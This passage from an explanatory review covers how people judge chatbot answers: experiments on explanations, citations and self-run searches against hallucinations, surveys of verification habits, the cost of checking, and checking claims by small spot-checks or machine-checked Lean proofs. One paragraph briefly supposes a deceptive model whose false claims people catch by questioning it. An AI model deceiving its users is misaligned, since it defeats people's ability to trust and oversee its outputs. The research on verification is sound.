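People agreed more often with Theta's wrong answers than with its right ones when they saw only the answer. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. This makes the rates much worse than in ordinary use, but comparing the rows is still informative. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

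Earlier experiments found that citations raise trust even when one is broken or all are random. This result need not conflict with them, because a link can reassure people who don't open it and still help those who do. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, and people opened at least one about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links themselves may not account for the whole gap. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

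Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. The pages were mostly accurate, but people who opened one when Theta was wrong still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. They may not have found the relevant line, and a short passage beside the answer would make it easier to find.

In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. One task was to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each later square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources and discovered the mistake. Rereading the calculation would not have revealed it, because the error was in the board size used to set up the calculation.

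Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in the main experiment contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

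A contradiction is easy to check because both conflicting statements are on the screen, so software that pointed out contradictions might help. But people in this experiment still accepted most of the answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. There were only three such explanations, and the questions they answered may have differed in other ways. Software that flags contradictions would also miss any false answer whose details are consistent.

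### Searching for evidence oneself

In all these experiments, the researchers had already selected the evidence. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who does the search. They asked 560 people in the United States to rate nine chatbot answers each, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). As in their earlier experiment on warnings, a third of the answers were genuine, a third contained minor hallucinations and a third contained major ones. The researchers generated the answers in August 2024 with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, using prompts to produce the false ones.

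One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question, which the researchers had saved in advance. A third group had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results. They were given a query, which they could change.

| Average accuracy rating | No search results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
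| Minor hallucinations | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Gap between genuine answers and minor hallucinations | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Both kinds of search lowered people's belief in hallucinations by about the same amount, but only people's own searches raised their belief in genuine answers. Someone who checks an answer needs to be able to confirm it as well as reject it, so people's own searches have a small advantage.

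Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may distrust an AI system when it presents evidence for its own answer, but accept evidence it presents against that answer. They rule out better search results as the explanation because the results were about equally relevant in both groups, and about 91% in each contained a correct answer. A simpler possible explanation is that people who ran their own search could open the pages and read on, while the others had only the saved results. The experiment can't separate the effect of doing the search from the effect of having more to read.

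Searching improved people's judgement, but even after their own search they rated minor hallucinations 3.42 on average, which is on the accurate side of the scale. They also felt more confident about their ratings of genuine answers than people without search results did. The experiment required them to search, so it doesn't show how many would have done so by choice.

People in both search groups gave the AI system itself a lower overall rating, about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55. An aid that exposes errors can make a product less popular than a rival that hides them, which gives developers a reason to leave it out. The lower ratings may partly reflect the extra work of reading search results, and people who choose to check may value the aid more.

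### Deciding whether to check

Aids for checking outputs help only the people who use them. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 38% said they always verified a chatbot's output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. These self-reports, from the winter of 2024–25, probably overstate how much people check. Some respondents who said they checked everything also admitted to accepting summaries without question. The paper also cites an industry report that fewer than one in three users regularly verify AI-generated content.

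One respondent gave three reasons for checking an answer: a mistake would do a lot of harm, the respondent knew too little to judge the answer unaided, or the answer seemed illogical. These reasons match the earlier rule, which weighs the likelihood and harm of an error against the effort of checking. The first reason concerns the harm, and the other two concern the likelihood, which people estimate partly from their own knowledge and how logical the answer seems.

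Many people relied on that last impression. One respondent said, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct". Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that 30% of the wrong answers seem strange but only 5% of the right ones do. Someone who checks only the strange answers will check 7.5% of all answers and find an error in 40% of those checks, compared with 10% if they chose answers at random. Intuition is therefore an efficient way to choose what to check, but this person never checks 70% of the errors. The better a model gets at writing plausible answers, the fewer of its errors will seem strange.

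Accepting a wrong answer can be a reasonable decision. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. When the person is unsure, relying on the system is sensible, even on the rare occasions it is wrong. Fok and Weld propose judging people by whether they relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right, given what they could know at the time. Most experiments on aids count every accepted error as overreliance, including errors that a sensible person would have had no reason to look for. But participants in these experiments usually had the evidence, or a link to it, in front of them.

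At work, the cost of checking can decide whether an AI tool is worth using at all. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of people who use language models regularly, concludes that a tool saves time only if

time to prompt + time to verify + time to repair < time to do the task the old way

Some of the people interviewed assumed an output was wrong until they checked it elsewhere. One opened several models at once and compared their answers, which is less reliable than it seems because models tend to share errors. Others stopped using the tool for tasks it could do, because dealing with its failures took too much effort.

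The design of an answer also affects how much effort it takes to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of recorded conversations with chatbots, distinguishes a link to the relevant document from an offer to find one. The user can check the link at once, whereas the offer requires another request and another generated reply. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that the way a system displays its uncertainty can also change how often people open links or search. People may check less when a display seems to give them enough information, which is useful only if the display is right.

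### Small checks and machine-checked proofs

People sometimes have to judge a claim whose full argument they could never reproduce. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes how they might do so by questioning the model and checking small details of its replies. The method limits the chance of accepting a false claim, even if the model is deceptive. Each further check lowers that chance but raises the chance of rejecting a true claim.

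Suppose a claim has to pass five independent checks. Suppose also that a false claim passes each check half the time, and a true claim passes each one 90% of the time because the person checking sometimes makes a mistake. (These numbers are made up.) A false claim then has about a 3% chance of passing all five (0.5⁵), and a true claim has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). The method works well only if each check is easy enough for people to do reliably, and nobody has yet measured how reliably they do them.

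Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a proof can have millions of steps and still be checked. If an AI system produced a Lean proof ten million lines long, a person reading one line every ten seconds would need more than three years without a break to read it all.

Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. People don't have to judge whether the argument sounds convincing, whether the AI system is usually right, or how it came to write a particular line. They still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted, that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and that the checking program works, but these are much smaller tasks than judging ten million lines. Like the path through Fok and Weld's maze, such a proof may take enormous effort to find, but a machine can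 follow it.

Most factual claims have no such check, because they don't follow from axioms. Whether pine martens robbed 22% of the artificial nests in the fed areas, for example, depends on what the martens did. A program can still test whether a link opens, whether a quoted sentence appears in the source and whether 13 × 745 makes 9,677. It can also confirm that the figure "22%" is in the capercaillie article. But someone has to read the article to see what the figure refers to, and the article alone can't show whether the figure is right.
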